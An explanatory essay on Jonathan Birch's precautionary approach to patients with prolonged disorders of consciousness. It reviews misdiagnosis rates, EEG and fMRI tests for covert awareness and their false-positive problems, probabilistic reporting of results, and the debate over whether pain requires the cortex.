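# Jonathan Birch on Disorders of Consciousness and Precaution in Clinical Care

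## What are disorders of consciousness, and why does Birch call for precaution?

A disorder of consciousness is a state in which a person either cannot wake or is awake with little or no sign of awareness. It usually results from severe brain injury, and its causes include cardiac arrest, stroke, head injury and tumours. If the state lasts and the person still has cycles of sleep and waking, clinicians call it a prolonged disorder of consciousness (PDOC). People in this state cannot say what they feel, and no existing test settles whether they feel anything. In *The Edge of Sentience*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024) argues that carers should never simply presume that these patients feel nothing. By sentience he means the capacity for valenced experiences, which are experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Having them does not require the ability to reflect, reason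 or speak.

Birch opens the book with the case of Kate Bainbridge. At 26 she contracted encephalomyelitis, an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord, and for about five months she slept and woke but responded to nothing. Staff gave her a tracheostomy (an opening in the windpipe) and a feeding tube. They presumed she was unconscious, so nobody told her what either was for. She later regained responsiveness, began communicating through a keyboard, and described having been afraid, in pain and puzzled that she never ate. Suction through the mouth was the worst part: "I tried to hold my breath to get away from all the pain."

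One case does not show how common this is, and her memories do not establish which week she regained awareness. But she felt painful procedures while the people performing them believed she felt nothing. She could describe this only because she recovered, and patients who never regain the ability to speak or type cannot report what they went through.

### What a clinician sees at the bedside

Diagnosis normally rests on behaviour. Birch draws his descriptions from the 2020 guidelines of Britain's Royal College of Physicians.

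Nobody can wake a patient in a coma. The patient has no sleep-wake cycle, does not act voluntarily, and does not respond to pain, sights or sounds. Comas rarely last longer than a few weeks. But hospital staff often use the word more loosely. Bodien, Busl and colleagues (2025) report in *Disorders of consciousness diagnosis, interventions, and prognostication for the intensivist* that intensive care staff tend to equate coma with a score of 3 to 8 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a quick rating designed to grade the severity of head injuries. Some patients in that range can follow a moving object with their eyes, or even obey a command.

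In the vegetative state, patients open their eyes and have periods of wakefulness. They may smile, grimace, groan, chew, grind their teeth or pull a limb away from something painful, and their eyes may briefly follow a moving object. Clinicians give this diagnosis when all of this behaviour looks like reflex or purposeless movement. PVS is the persistent form. Many specialists now prefer the name "unresponsive wakefulness syndrome" because "vegetative" resembles the insult "vegetable". Birch also dislikes the old name, but he keeps it because it is still widely used and because these patients are not fully unresponsive.

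A patient in the minimally conscious state (MCS) shows some voluntary behaviour, but inconsistently. Patients in MCS minus show no sign of language, but they may follow a moving target with their eyes, scratch at a particular spot, tug at a bed sheet or reach for the place that hurts. Patients in MCS plus also show signs of language, such as following a simple command or signalling yes and no. Clinicians say patients have emerged from MCS once they can answer yes-or-no questions accurately or use everyday objects for their purpose.

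Birch uses a comparison from the anaesthesiologist Emery Brown to make these conditions seem less alien. Anyone who wakes from a general anaesthetic probably spends a few minutes in states that work much like the vegetative and minimally conscious ones, and nobody thinks that person has lost their dignity or their rights.

The number of people affected is uncertain. Birch gives 2 to 3 new cases of PDOC per 100,000 people each year, or 8,000 to 9,000 a year in the United States. This is based on Wade's estimate of 2.6 per 100,000 in *How many patients in a prolonged disorder of consciousness*, which covers only brain damage with a sudden onset. Wade advised health services to plan for about 5 per 100,000, to include people who reach the same state through dementia, Huntington's disease, multiple sclerosis and other progressive diseases. Half of that figure is an assumption, because Wade found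 no study of how often progressive disease ends this way, and he thought the true number might well be higher. Wired-Gov's *Prolonged Disorders of Consciousness*, a British briefing from July 2022, states that no reliable statistics exist.

### Two layers of uncertainty

Birch distinguishes two ways a diagnosis can mislead. A clinician may apply the behavioural criteria wrongly, or may apply them correctly and still be wrong about what the patient experiences, because behaviour is a poor guide to experience.

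In practice, the criteria can lead to misdiagnosis because the clinician has to decide whether a gaze is sustained or fleeting, and whether a patient who moved a hand after a command was obeying it or would have moved anyway. Birch puts the rate of misdiagnosis at around 40 per cent. A main source for that figure is *Diagnostic accuracy of the vegetative and minimally conscious state* (Schnakers, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues, 2009).

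The researchers followed 103 patients in Belgian hospitals and rehabilitation centres. In each place, the clinical team pooled its daily observations and agreed on a diagnosis. If any member disagreed, the team recorded the diagnosis as uncertain. A researcher then examined each patient once with the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised (CRS-R), a structured examination of hearing, vision, movement, speech, communication and arousal. Responses must be repeated to count; a response to a command, for example, must appear in three out of four trials. Of the 44 patients whom the teams had diagnosed as vegetative, 18 (41 per cent) met the criteria for the minimally conscious state, eight of them because of eye movements alone. Sixteen of the 18 patients with an uncertain diagnosis also met these criteria.

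The error rate was 48 per cent among the 29 long-term patients and 27 per cent among the 15 recent ones. Schnakers and colleagues report this difference as significant, but a chi-square test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.17, so chance could easily explain it. A larger worry is that the researchers already knew the team's diagnosis, which may have biased them towards finding what the team had missed. They acknowledge this but argue that the scale limits such bias because it requires repetition.

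Later studies report similar figures. In *The Vegetative State*, van Erp, Lavrijsen and colleagues (2015) searched the whole of the Netherlands for patients, found most of them in nursing homes, and tested 41 whose doctors considered them vegetative. Seventeen (41 per cent) showed signs of consciousness, though the paper gives the figure as 39 per cent, which would fit a total of 44 patients. One patient had been able to catch a ball for years, which staff had put down to reflex. Another made a distinctive face and sound whenever someone presented an ice cream.

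In Hangzhou, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *The misdiagnosis of prolonged disorders of consciousness by a clinical consensus*, examined 89 patients with a vegetative diagnosis. After a single CRS-R session, 24.7 per cent were reclassified as minimally conscious, rising to 38.2 per cent after five or more sessions in a week. Responsiveness fluctuates from day to day, so one session will miss some minimally conscious patients. But Wang and colleagues also used each patient's highest result as the final diagnosis, so further testing could raise the rate but not lower it, and any false positives would be included. In November 2025, Schnakers, Overbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus on covert awareness*, still gave a rate of nearly 40 per cent.

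When a "vegetative" diagnosis is corrected, the usual change is a single step up to minimally conscious, often because the patient's gaze follows a mirror. The 40 per cent figure therefore doesn't mean that 40 per cent of "vegetative" patients are fully aware. Only 2 of the 17 Dutch patients were more than minimally conscious. Wade (2018) reviewed the misdiagnosis studies and concluded that apparently vegetative patients rarely have good awareness. That is a fair reading of the numbers, and a reason to be cautious about what we infer from Bainbridge. It matters less for the question of suffering, since a person might feel pain without what Wade would call good awareness.

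*From scales to circuits*, a December 2025 study of brain connectivity, also describes growing scepticism about whether certain items on the CRS-R, including visual fixation, are signs of consciousness at all. Three of the Belgian patients changed category on fixation alone. Not counting those changes lowers the rate from 41 to 34 per cent, which is still about one in three. Many early decisions are made in intensive care units, which Bodien and colleagues say rarely use the full CRS-R. It takes 25 to 35 minutes, although versions that take less than ten minutes now exist.

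Better examination cannot remove the other layer of uncertainty. To show awareness at the bedside, a patient has to hear a request, understand it, form an intention and then move. Damage affecting any of these steps would produce the same lack of response. Bodien and colleagues report that brain recordings have detected responses to commands in roughly 15 to 25 per cent of patients who do not visibly follow any. A patient who also fails that test might still feel pain. Birch therefore does not treat the problem as one that more training would fix, since carers would still have to act under some uncertainty.

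### Birch's precautionary framework

Birch begins by asking whether a patient is a *sentience candidate*, rather than whether the patient is sentient, which nobody can answer to general satisfaction. A being is a sentience candidate if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify risks to the being's welfare and design precautions against them. Birch attaches no number to "realistic possibility". British government analysts reserve the phrase for chances of about 40 per cent or more, but he thinks that threshold too demanding.

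Birch deliberately starts from a modest ethical duty not to cause gratuitous suffering, whether on purpose or through recklessness or negligence. He calls suffering gratuitous if the activity that causes it is indefensible or if the people responsible fail to take proportionate precautions. It may be indefensible to clear a patient's airway without considering whether it hurts, even though the procedure itself is defensible. This duty gives no guidance where people disagree about who can suffer, as *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a critical review of Birch's book, points out. Birch therefore adds a second principle, that if a being is a sentience candidate, it is reckless or negligent to make decisions that put it at risk of suffering without considering what precautions would be proportionate.

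Birch's call for precaution rests on a claim about the consequences of error. Wrongly treating a patient as unfeeling risks appalling suffering, whereas the risk he singles out in wrongly treating a patient as sentient is false hope among friends and relatives, which he thinks clear communication can manage. In a 2026 commentary, Żuradzki asks for a more domain-sensitive justification for giving priority to avoiding the first error. The request is reasonable even in the clinic, where false hope is not the only harm to consider. Bodien and colleagues list painkillers and sedatives among the things that can mask awareness, so giving them as a precaution against pain could make it harder to notice that a patient is regaining consciousness. That is a reason to choose and time the drugs with care, but it hardly supports presuming that the patient feels nothing.

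Birch wants a citizens' panel, rather than doctors or ethicists, to decide which precautions are proportionate. How much risk to accept is a question of values, and he sees no reason to think that anyone is an expert on how to weigh conflicting values. Scientists would first judge whether a being is a sentience candidate, and the panel would then choose the precautions. It would consist of at least 150 people, drawn at random from the population, who deliberate in groups of 10 to 25. The panel could add people whose perspective it lacked, such as those who have recovered from a disorder of consciousness. Experts would supply facts on request and keep their opinions about the right policy to themselves.

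The panel would put each option through four tests. One option might be a rule that staff must explain every procedure to an unresponsive patient before they begin. Birch does not propose this rule, but Bainbridge's story suggests it.

- **Permissibility in principle.** Could the measure form part of an ethical response at all, given human rights law and the values the public shares? Explaining things to patients plainly could.
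- **Adequacy.** Does it bring the risk down to an acceptable level or, failing that, as far down as any permissible option would? An explanation might ease fear. It would do nothing about the pain of suction, so a panel would probably want more.
- **Reasonable necessity.** Does it impose costs beyond those needed to achieve adequacy? A minute of a nurse's time seems fine; a requirement that a consultant attend would be harder to defend.
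- **Consistency.** Does it fit with how people handle comparable risks, and does it create new ones? Relatives might take the explanations as a sign that the patient understands, and staff would have to deal with that.

Most citizens have no training in the science, which is difficult, so their competence is an obvious worry. Birch replies that the four tests never require them to settle a scientific dispute. He grants that no panel member knows what it is like to be the patient, but a panel of experts wouldn't know either. As a weaker substitute, a clinician who has to decide the same day can ask whether the decision could be justified to a citizens' panel.

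The philosopher Farhan Lakhany raised a more basic objection in 2026, arguing that the framework cannot both stay neutral between theories of consciousness and guide action. Birch counts biopsychism, the view that all living things are conscious, as a reasonable position, yet he requires a kind of evidence that biopsychists consider irrelevant. Keeping this requirement means siding against biopsychism, but dropping it would make every plant and microbe a candidate, and the framework could no longer guide action.

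The dilemma has little force for human patients. Biopsychists and their opponents can agree that a living person with a damaged brain might feel something. The broad standard would be useless if applied to all living things, but it is usable on a ward, where treating every patient as a candidate gives staff definite guidance. A milder version of the objection remains. Some neuroscientists hold that experience requires widespread activity in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, so calling a patient with massive cortical damage a candidate gives some weight to rival theories. Birch accepts this. He asks only that the rival view be credible enough to take seriously, which is a commitment about evidence, but a much smaller one than choosing a theory.

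Six of the book's 26 proposals concern these patients, covering pain relief, diagnostic labels, and the ending of life-sustaining treatment. Birch believes a case can be made that each is proportionate, but he offers them for public debate and says he does not want to pre-judge what a panel would decide.

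## Can brain recordings show that an unresponsive patient is conscious?

A patient who cannot move may still be able to follow an instruction that requires no movement. Researchers test for this by asking patients to imagine something, or to try to move, while recording their brain activity. They mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen, or electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. A patient whose brain activity matches the commands, but who shows no physical response to them, has cognitive-motor dissociation (CMD), known informally as covert consciousness.

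### Tennis and the rooms of a house

Owen, Coleman and colleagues (2006), in *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State*, scanned a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state since a road accident five months earlier. They asked her to imagine playing tennis for 30 seconds at a time, with rest in between. They also asked her to imagine walking through the rooms of her house, again alternating with rest. In healthy people, imagining tennis activates the supplementary motor area, which helps to plan movements, while imagining the walk activates areas involved in navigation. The researchers compared her brain activity during each task with her activity at rest and found both patterns, which resembled those of healthy volunteers.

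Her brain activity lasted until she was told to rest, whereas an automatic response to the word "tennis", which might occur without awareness, should fade within seconds. A later experiment gives stronger evidence against an automatic response. In *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness* (2010), Monti, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues scanned 54 patients and found five who could perform such tasks. They then asked one of these patients yes-or-no questions about his life, telling him to imagine tennis for "yes" and moving around his house for "no". The cue to respond was always the word "answer", so it could not have caused the difference in brain activity. According to the review *Disorders of Consciousness, Language and Communication Following Severe Brain Injury*, he answered five of six questions correctly. The sixth produced almost no activity, rather than a wrong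 answer.

The other 49 patients may or may not have been conscious. The task doesn't require movement, but as in a bedside examination, a conscious patient could still fail to hear or understand the instruction, or to keep up the effort for several half-minute periods.

In the largest study of CMD, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (2024), Bodien, Allanson and colleagues gave command tasks to 241 patients who did not visibly follow commands, and recorded their brain activity with fMRI, EEG or both. Sixty of them (25 per cent) responded on the recordings. The researchers also tested 112 patients who could follow commands at the bedside. Only 43 of those (38 per cent) responded on the recordings, so the tests missed the other 62 per cent. About two thirds of all participants had only one kind of test, which may account for some of the misses.

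The 25 per cent figure comes from 241 patients, who included people in a coma and people in MCS minus, who already show some voluntary behaviour, as well as people diagnosed as vegetative. It is often misquoted as applying to patients diagnosed as vegetative, both in *Can she hear me?*, a 2026 article on suffering in CMD, and in Wandrey's *Patient values and inductive risk in disorders of consciousness*. The 241 were also not a random sample of all such patients. Their median age was about 38, and half had their bedside examination more than 7.9 months after the injury.

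### Guessing the command from the EEG

Few intensive care patients can safely spend an hour in a scanner, but staff can record EEG at the bedside and repeat it. In *Detection of Brain Activation in Unresponsive Patients with Acute Brain Injury*, Claassen, Doyle and colleagues (2019) used EEG on 104 patients, starting within days of the injury. Birch (2023) takes this study as his main example in *Medical AI, Inductive Risk, and the Communication of Uncertainty*.

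A recorded voice told each patient to keep opening and closing one hand, and then to stop. A full recording contained 48 trials, in six blocks of eight. For each patient, the researchers trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort data into categories, to guess from that patient's EEG which command the patient had just heard. The guesses should be no better than chance if the patient is not responding, so clearly better guesses mean that brain activity differs between "keep going" and "stop". The guesses beat chance at the usual threshold of p < 0.05 in at least one recording from 16 of the 104 patients (15 per cent).

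In their supplement, Claassen and colleagues wrote that five of the 16 had probably passed by chance. Birch points out that this does not follow. Five is roughly how many would pass by chance if none of the 104 were responding. If some are responding, fewer remain who could pass by chance, so five is closer to an upper limit than a best estimate, provided the test really has a 5 per cent error rate. If nobody were responding, the odds of 16 passes would be well under one in a thousand, so most of the 16 were probably responding, though nobody can tell a family which ones.

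A year later, 7 of the 16 patients who passed the test (44 per cent) could look after themselves for at least eight hours a day, compared with 12 of the 84 who failed (14 per cent). Inside Precision Medicine's *covert brain activity predicts recovery after acute brain injury* reports a later study in which CMD predicted recovery better than age, cause or extent of injury. A positive result is therefore useful for prognosis, but most of the patients who recovered in the earlier study had failed the test. The link also doesn't prove that the test detects consciousness, since a less damaged brain might be more likely both to produce a positive EEG and to recover.

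The number of patients who pass depends heavily on the statistical method. Cruse, Chennu and colleagues reported in 2011 that three of 16 vegetative patients responded on EEG when asked to imagine closing a hand or wiggling their toes. Goldfine and colleagues reanalysed the same recordings in 2013 with a different way of testing the classifier, a different calculation of p-values and a correction for multiple tests. They found no responders. Cruse's team accepted none of the criticisms and worried that such conservative corrections would miss patients who were responding. Birch does not take a side on the mathematics, but he thinks the two groups have different attitudes to false positives and false negatives.

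### The evidence from 2026

In October 2026 Claassen's team at Columbia University published a study in *Brain* in which patients used their EEG to control a beeping tone. According to Healthcare in Europe's *BCI could help comatose patients communicate* (2026), the team tested 41 unresponsive patients a few days after they were admitted with a brain injury. Each patient heard the tone through headphones and a voice asking them to change it by trying to open and close their hands. A computer analysed the EEG as it came in and adjusted the tone, so the patient could hear whether the attempt was working.

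Lenz (2026), in *Jeder Dritte im scheinbaren Koma steuert einen Computer mit Gedanken*, reports that 13 of the 41 patients succeeded, including every patient in whom a separate examination had found CMD. That agreement is encouraging, but the other successes are harder to interpret. The examination may have missed CMD in those patients, or some of the tones may have changed by chance. Lenz also reports that patients who controlled the tone regained consciousness and independence markedly more often. The study took place at one hospital, and the system does not yet allow conversation, though the team eventually wants patients to be able to tell staff that they are hungry or in pain. An earlier version was meant to let patients act whenever they wanted, as someone in pain would need to, instead of waiting for a cue. Eliseyev, Gonzales and colleagues (2021), in *Development of a brain-computer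 interface for patients in the critical care setting*, tried it with 18 intensive care patients.

Some "covert" responses may be movements too small to see. In *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients*, Cheng, Swarna and colleagues (2025) filmed comatose patients and tracked the movement of individual pores while a recording told them to open their eyes, smile or stick out their tongue. The software detected a response to "open your eyes" in 30 of 36 patients, while clinicians saw eye-opening in 25, and it detected the response 4.1 days earlier on average. Some of these detections could be spontaneous eyelid movements, since the software counted a session as positive if movement followed three of ten commands. But a second program could often identify from the movement which command the patient had heard, which is harder to explain as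 spontaneous movement.

The most serious recent challenge to EEG testing came in November 2026 with *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, by Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues. *False-Positive Calls* applied a "ghost response check" to ten published methods. Young, Nagel and colleagues had proposed this check earlier that year in *Covert consciousness*. It involves running an analysis on recordings in which nobody gave the patient a task, and counting how often it still finds a response. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues took ordinary EEG recordings from 974 patients, laid an imaginary schedule of commands over them, and ran each method as if the commands had been real, so every positive result was false.

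In the first group of patients, three of the ten methods gave positive results for 14 to 23 per cent. Their rates were 12.5 to 24.8 per cent in 730 new patients, with every rule fixed beforehand, and 11.5 to 27.3 per cent in 544 people in a coma after cardiac arrest. The other seven methods had rates of 0 to 6.9 per cent in the first group. The highest was Claassen's, which fell to 3.4 per cent in the 730 new patients. In a study of 104 people, Claassen's two rates would produce about seven and about four false positives, compared with the 16 positives originally reported, so the original result holds up fairly well.

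The three high rates had different causes:

- **Goldfine's 2011 method** compares the strength of brain rhythms under different commands, and it treated overlapping measurements of the same stretch of EEG as independent. This is much like the mistake for which Goldfine had criticised Cruse. A corrected version called only 0.8 per cent of the new patients positive, and still detected 93.4 per cent of sessions in which stroke patients alternated between imagining movement and resting. It rarely distinguished imagining one hand from imagining the other, so a positive result may show only that the patient was engaged in some task.
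- **The 2026 method of du Bois, Korik and colleagues**, from *Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness*, searches through many settings and moments for the classifier's best performance. A long search will usually find something. The rule decides who starts training with a brain-computer interface, however, and is not the paper's full evidence of a response. When Gorenshtein and colleagues also required the paper's test against chance, the rate in their version fell from 22.2 to 2.3 per cent.
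- **Guger's 2018 method** looks for a particular brain response to touches that the patient has been asked to count. Its threshold amounts to at least three correct guesses out of ten, with a one in eight chance of getting each one right. Luck alone would produce that about 12 per cent of the time.

Repetition made this last problem much worse. Under Guger's rule, 14.1 per cent of 639 patients tested positive after one run, but 62.9 per cent had at least one positive after seven. This is about what would happen if each run had an independent 12 to 14 per cent chance of a positive result. Clinicians have good reason to repeat tests, because responsiveness fluctuates. But unless the threshold is adjusted for the number of tests, repeated testing makes a false diagnosis more likely.

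Claassen's team corrected for repeated recordings using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false results among the positives. Birch thinks this protects individual patients too weakly. He writes that if staff made 100 recordings of one patient, a misattribution would be very likely despite the correction. That is wrong for a patient who never responds. All of that patient's positives would be false, so limiting the expected false share to 5 per cent also limits the chance of getting any positive at all to 5 per cent, at least if the recordings are independent. The protection fails if staff stop at the first uncorrected positive.

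Gorenshtein and colleagues note that they measured false calls in recordings made without commands, and that a patient who hears commands but does not follow them might produce a different rate. Their results do not show that the patients in the original studies were false positives. They rebuilt most methods from published descriptions, without the manufacturers' software or review by the original researchers. When they had two of the methods rebuilt again from the same papers, the two versions disagreed badly. For the du Bois method, one version called 96.0 per cent of the recordings positive and the other called 26.5 per cent of the same recordings positive. The repeated runs were sections of one recording, not tests on separate days. They also stress that a method can miss conscious patients. Another method detected only nine of 47 awake stroke patients whom researchers had asked to imagine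 moving their hands. They recommend reporting two rates with any positive result: the rate of false calls under the exact rule used, including the number of runs allowed, and the rate of detection in people known to be responding.

Even if a patient's brain certainly responded, the patient might not be conscious. Birch cites evidence that sleeping people can produce task-relevant brain responses to speech and later report having been unconscious. He still thinks a response makes consciousness more likely, on any view in which experience normally helps people act on what they hear. That seems right, and it is hard to imagine that the man who answered Monti's questions did so without awareness. But a response reveals little about what the patient's experience is like. It could be close to that of a healthy adult, or fragmentary and brief.

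### Who should decide where the threshold goes?

A strict threshold produces more missed responsiveness, Birch's term for failing to detect a patient who is responding. A lenient one produces more misattributed responsiveness, where clinicians declare that a patient is responsive when the patient is not. Statistical rules cannot determine how many errors of one kind are worth accepting to avoid one of the other. Researchers make that value judgement when they choose a threshold. Birch does not blame them for it, but he objects that the choice is hidden in the software and the family receives only a yes or a no.

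Missing a responsive patient seems worse than wrongly identifying one, because doctors may withdraw treatment from someone who was aware and might have recovered, and people may stop talking to a patient who can hear them. But a false positive can do harm beyond false hope. It may lead a family to continue treatment that the patient would have refused, perhaps past the early period in which withdrawing a ventilator would allow a quick death. Some families long for a sign of awareness, but others dread it because it would mean that the patient may be suffering, and a false positive could make them more likely to end treatment.

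Birch proposes that the software report a probability instead of a verdict. The first step is to convert the p-value into a *Bayes factor bound*:

BFB = 1 / (−e × p × ln p)

Here e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. The bound is the largest factor by which a result with this p-value can multiply the odds that the patient is responding. At p = 0.01 it is about 8. The clinician supplies a prior, which is their estimate of the probability of a response before the test, and the software multiplies the prior odds by the bound. A prior of 10 per cent gives odds of 1 to 9, which the result can raise to at most about 8 to 9, a probability of 47 per cent.

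| p-value | Bound | Prior 0.1% | Prior 10% | Prior 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5 | at most 0.2% | at most 21% | at most 45% |
| 0.01 | 8 | at most 0.8% | at most 47% | at most 73% |
| 0.001 | 53 | at most 5% | at most 86% | at most 95% |

A result that only just reaches p = 0.05 is weak evidence. With a 10 per cent prior, which is close to what Birch derives from Claassen's data, the patient is still at least three times as likely not to be responding as to be responding. The last step is to express the probability in standard words, so a family might hear that a response is "at most moderately likely", with a warning that a conscious patient may fail to respond. Families may remember "moderately likely" and forget "at most", even though the true probability could be far below that bound.

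The formula also needs a restriction that Birch leaves out. It holds only for p-values below about 0.37. Above that, the bound should be set to 1. Without this restriction, a p-value of 0.9, which gives no support for a response, would appear to favour one by up to 3.9 to 1.

He suggests combining several recordings by multiplying their bounds, which gives a valid upper limit if the recordings are independent. A deeper problem is that a valid bound is never below 1, so a negative recording can never lower the product. After one result of p = 0.01 and nine failures, the product would still be 8. Chance results also push it upwards, which is the problem of repeated runs again. For a patient who never responds, the product would typically be about 4 after ten recordings and 19 after twenty, enough to raise a 10 per cent prior to as much as 33 per cent and 68 per cent respectively.

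A better method would estimate how often real responders pass and fail, so that failures could also count as evidence. Suppose a test detects 38 per cent of responders, the rate among patients who followed commands at the bedside, and wrongly passes 5 per cent of everyone else. If a patient had a 25 per cent prior probability of being a responder, one failure would lower it to about 18 per cent.

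A clinician's prior probability that a patient is aware affects the conclusion as much as the EEG result does. A clinician who starts at 0.1 per cent will still end below 1 per cent after a result of p = 0.01, and Birch recognises that his proposal could therefore let doctors dismiss patients as unconscious. He wants professional bodies to require priors close to the highest realistic estimate of how common covert awareness is, with small departures for clinical reasons. In setting that estimate, he would have them consider theories on which experience can survive massive damage to the cortex. But this confuses the probability that a patient is conscious with the probability that they would respond to spoken commands. Such theories can raise the first without raising the second, because a patient might feel pain without being able to understand a sentence.

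Wandrey agrees with reporting degrees of evidence but objects to letting the patient's values influence the prior. Suppose a daughter says that her mother would have dreaded a false positive. The clinician lowers the prior, the software reports that a response is unlikely, and the family stops treatment because the mother would not have wanted to be kept alive unconscious. The mother's supposed attitude to error has changed the evidence used to make the decision. Wandrey proposes that clinicians set priors by a common standard, combine all available test results into a graded judgement, and then consider the patient's values when deciding what to do.

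Birch's paper is ambiguous about whether the patient's values may change the prior. It says that departures from the standard prior need clinical evidence, but it also relies on the family to bring in the patient's values when the prior is discussed. Those values can't play a role at that stage if only evidence may change the prior, and Wandrey's objection applies if values may change it too. Her proposal is better, and it keeps what is most useful in Birch's, since a family that receives a probability can decide for itself how much certainty it needs.

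Wandrey also cites a review in which relatives wrongly predicted patients' treatment preferences about a third of the time. This counts less against Birch in particular, because Wandrey's own proposal also relies on relatives for the treatment decision. Her point about the burden on relatives is stronger, because they already report guilt after making such decisions, and under Birch's scheme they might also wonder whether their own answer had changed the test result.

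## Could patients who fail every test still suffer, and what should their carers assume?

A patient can feel pain without the hearing, understanding and sustained effort that a command test requires, so a failed test is poor evidence that the patient cannot suffer. Nor does failing show that the patient did not understand the command. In *Can she hear me?*, the palliative care specialist Alice Hawkins describes an fMRI study in which three patients appeared not to follow commands. One later recovered enough to report that she had understood the task and tried to do it.

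A more sensitive test might have detected her effort, but it could not help a patient who no longer understands speech and can still feel a needle. Whether such patients exist depends on which parts of the brain produce feelings, and neuroscientists disagree about that.

### Does pain need the cortex?

In 1994 a task force convened by five American medical societies issued a consensus statement on PVS. The task force held that awareness of pain depends on the cortex and concluded that PVS patients were "unaware and insensate". Its members knew that these patients grimace and cry, but they attributed these behaviours to lower parts of the brain working without consciousness. They also called the patients "unconscious by definition", but this does not show that a patient diagnosed with PVS is unconscious, because doctors make the diagnosis by observing behaviour and cannot observe whether the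 patient meets the definition.

In *Does any aspect of mind survive brain damage...?*, Panksepp, Fuchs and colleagues (2007) argue that the task force confused being in pain with being aware that one is in pain. They think raw feelings such as fear, rage, thirst and pain arise below the cortex. Panksepp gave a central role to the periaqueductal gray (PAG), a small region of the midbrain at the top of the brainstem. The injuries that cause PVS usually do most damage to the cortex, the thalamus beneath it and the connections between them, so the source of raw feeling might survive.

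Much of the evidence comes from animals. Electrical stimulation below the cortex can make a rat forage, flee or attack, and rats will switch the current on or off depending on which of these it produces. The PAG responds to the weakest currents, but stimulating the cortex rarely produces an emotional reaction. Rats also still play if researchers destroy their cortex soon after birth. Some children are born with almost no cortex, a condition called hydranencephaly. Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?* describes how the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker spent a week at Disney World in 2004 with five families of such children. The children giggled, played with toys and reacted emotionally to events around them, and Merker could not believe that they felt nothing.

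This evidence is weaker for adults with brain injuries. A brain that develops without a cortex may organise itself differently from one that loses its cortex at 40, and Panksepp and colleagues accept that the later loss is far more disabling. The brainstem can also be damaged. They write that severe brainstem damage is rare in PVS, but they also cite an MRI study of 80 vegetative patients in which the most frequent combination of injuries included the brainstem. Their theory gives less reason to expect feeling in a patient whose midbrain is badly damaged.

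Someone could also accept all of these observations and deny that any feeling is involved. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux believes that circuits below the cortex produce freezing, flight and sweating unconsciously, and that fear is felt only when the cortex represents this activity a second time. Birch compares the midbrain, on this view, to a screen's power cable, because the screen goes dark without it even though the cable doesn't carry the picture.

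Some experiments suggest that people can evaluate things without feeling anything. Piotr Winkielman and colleagues showed volunteers happy or angry faces too briefly for them to report seeing one, then let them pour themselves a drink. Thirsty volunteers drank 280 per cent more after happy faces than after angry ones, but their ratings of their own mood did not change to match. However, their mood may have shifted too slightly for them to notice, and experiments of this type have often failed to replicate.

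The cortical view still dominates. Matthias Michel, a philosopher at MIT, defends it in Scientific American using research on vision. The first wave of brain activity seems to be unconscious, and people report seeing something only once signals circulate within the cortex. Michel thinks even the experience of a dim light needs a cortex or something like it. But he would be impressed if stimulating deeper regions restored the sensation of pain to a person who had lost it through cortical damage. Focused ultrasound may make that experiment possible.

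But the rival view has serious defenders. Baron and Devor argue for it in the case of pain in *Might pain be experienced in the brainstem rather than in the cerebral cortex?* Sal-Sarria, Solms and Turnbull (2026) argue in *When does consciousness arise?* that consciousness as a whole is based in the brainstem's systems for feeling. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who leans towards the cortex, told Scientific American that he would not be terribly surprised if some basic forms of consciousness turned out not to need it.

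Birch is not convinced that midbrain activity is enough for feeling. He regards the question as open and the task force's view as reasonable, but he objects to the certainty with which the task force stated it in a document that doctors would use to guide treatment. He argues that because Panksepp's theory is a credible reading of a large body of evidence, doctors should treat continuing pain and pleasure as a realistic possibility in every patient diagnosed as vegetative, including those who show no trace of CMD.

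### What scans show about pain

Scans of patients' brains during painful stimulation have not resolved the dispute. In *Cortical processing of noxious somatosensory stimuli in the persistent vegetative state*, Laureys and colleagues (2002) scanned 15 unsedated PVS patients and 15 healthy volunteers using positron emission tomography (PET), which can map blood flow in the brain. They stimulated a nerve in the arm with strong electrical pulses that the volunteers described as highly unpleasant to painful.

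The patients' brains were using energy at about 40 per cent of the normal rate. But Graham (2018) reports in *Can they Feel?* that in all 15 patients the pulses activated the midbrain, the thalamus and the primary somatosensory cortex, where signals from the body first reach the cortex. The activity went no further, and the primary area appeared to be cut off from the higher cortical areas it normally connects to.

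If pain requires those higher areas, these patients probably felt nothing. But if it arises in the midbrain, which responded in every patient, they may all have been in pain. The experiment can't show which view is right, because both predict this pattern.

A second PET experiment, on seven patients whose brains had been starved of oxygen, found more activity in the cortex, including the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. Graham associates these two areas with the unpleasantness of pain, but he still doubts that the patients felt any pain, because the areas did not seem to be communicating with the rest of the cortex. That is a fair inference on the cortical view, but it means that the case against pain depends more on this apparent lack of communication than on a lack of activity.

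Patients in MCS show more of the higher cortical activity that the cortical view requires, and Hawkins takes this as a sign that they have some capacity to process pain. The studies are small, with one comparing five MCS patients with 15 in PVS and 15 healthy people. Brain scans therefore give good reason to treat pain in MCS, but not to withhold treatment in PVS.

Graham draws a narrower conclusion than Birch. He accepts that most vegetative patients are unlikely to feel pain but argues that those with CMD probably can, so carers should protect them from pain and give them pleasant experiences. His argument does not rely on the midbrain theory, but it protects only patients whom a test has identified. The tests miss many people who can follow commands at the bedside, and those patients would go unprotected, as would anyone who can feel but cannot understand.

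### Treating signs of pain as pain

In Proposal 1, Birch recommends that clinicians interpret signs of pain or distress in a patient with any disorder of consciousness as they would in a conscious patient, and give pain relief. They should not reserve pain relief for patients with a particular diagnosis, such as the minimally conscious state (MCS).

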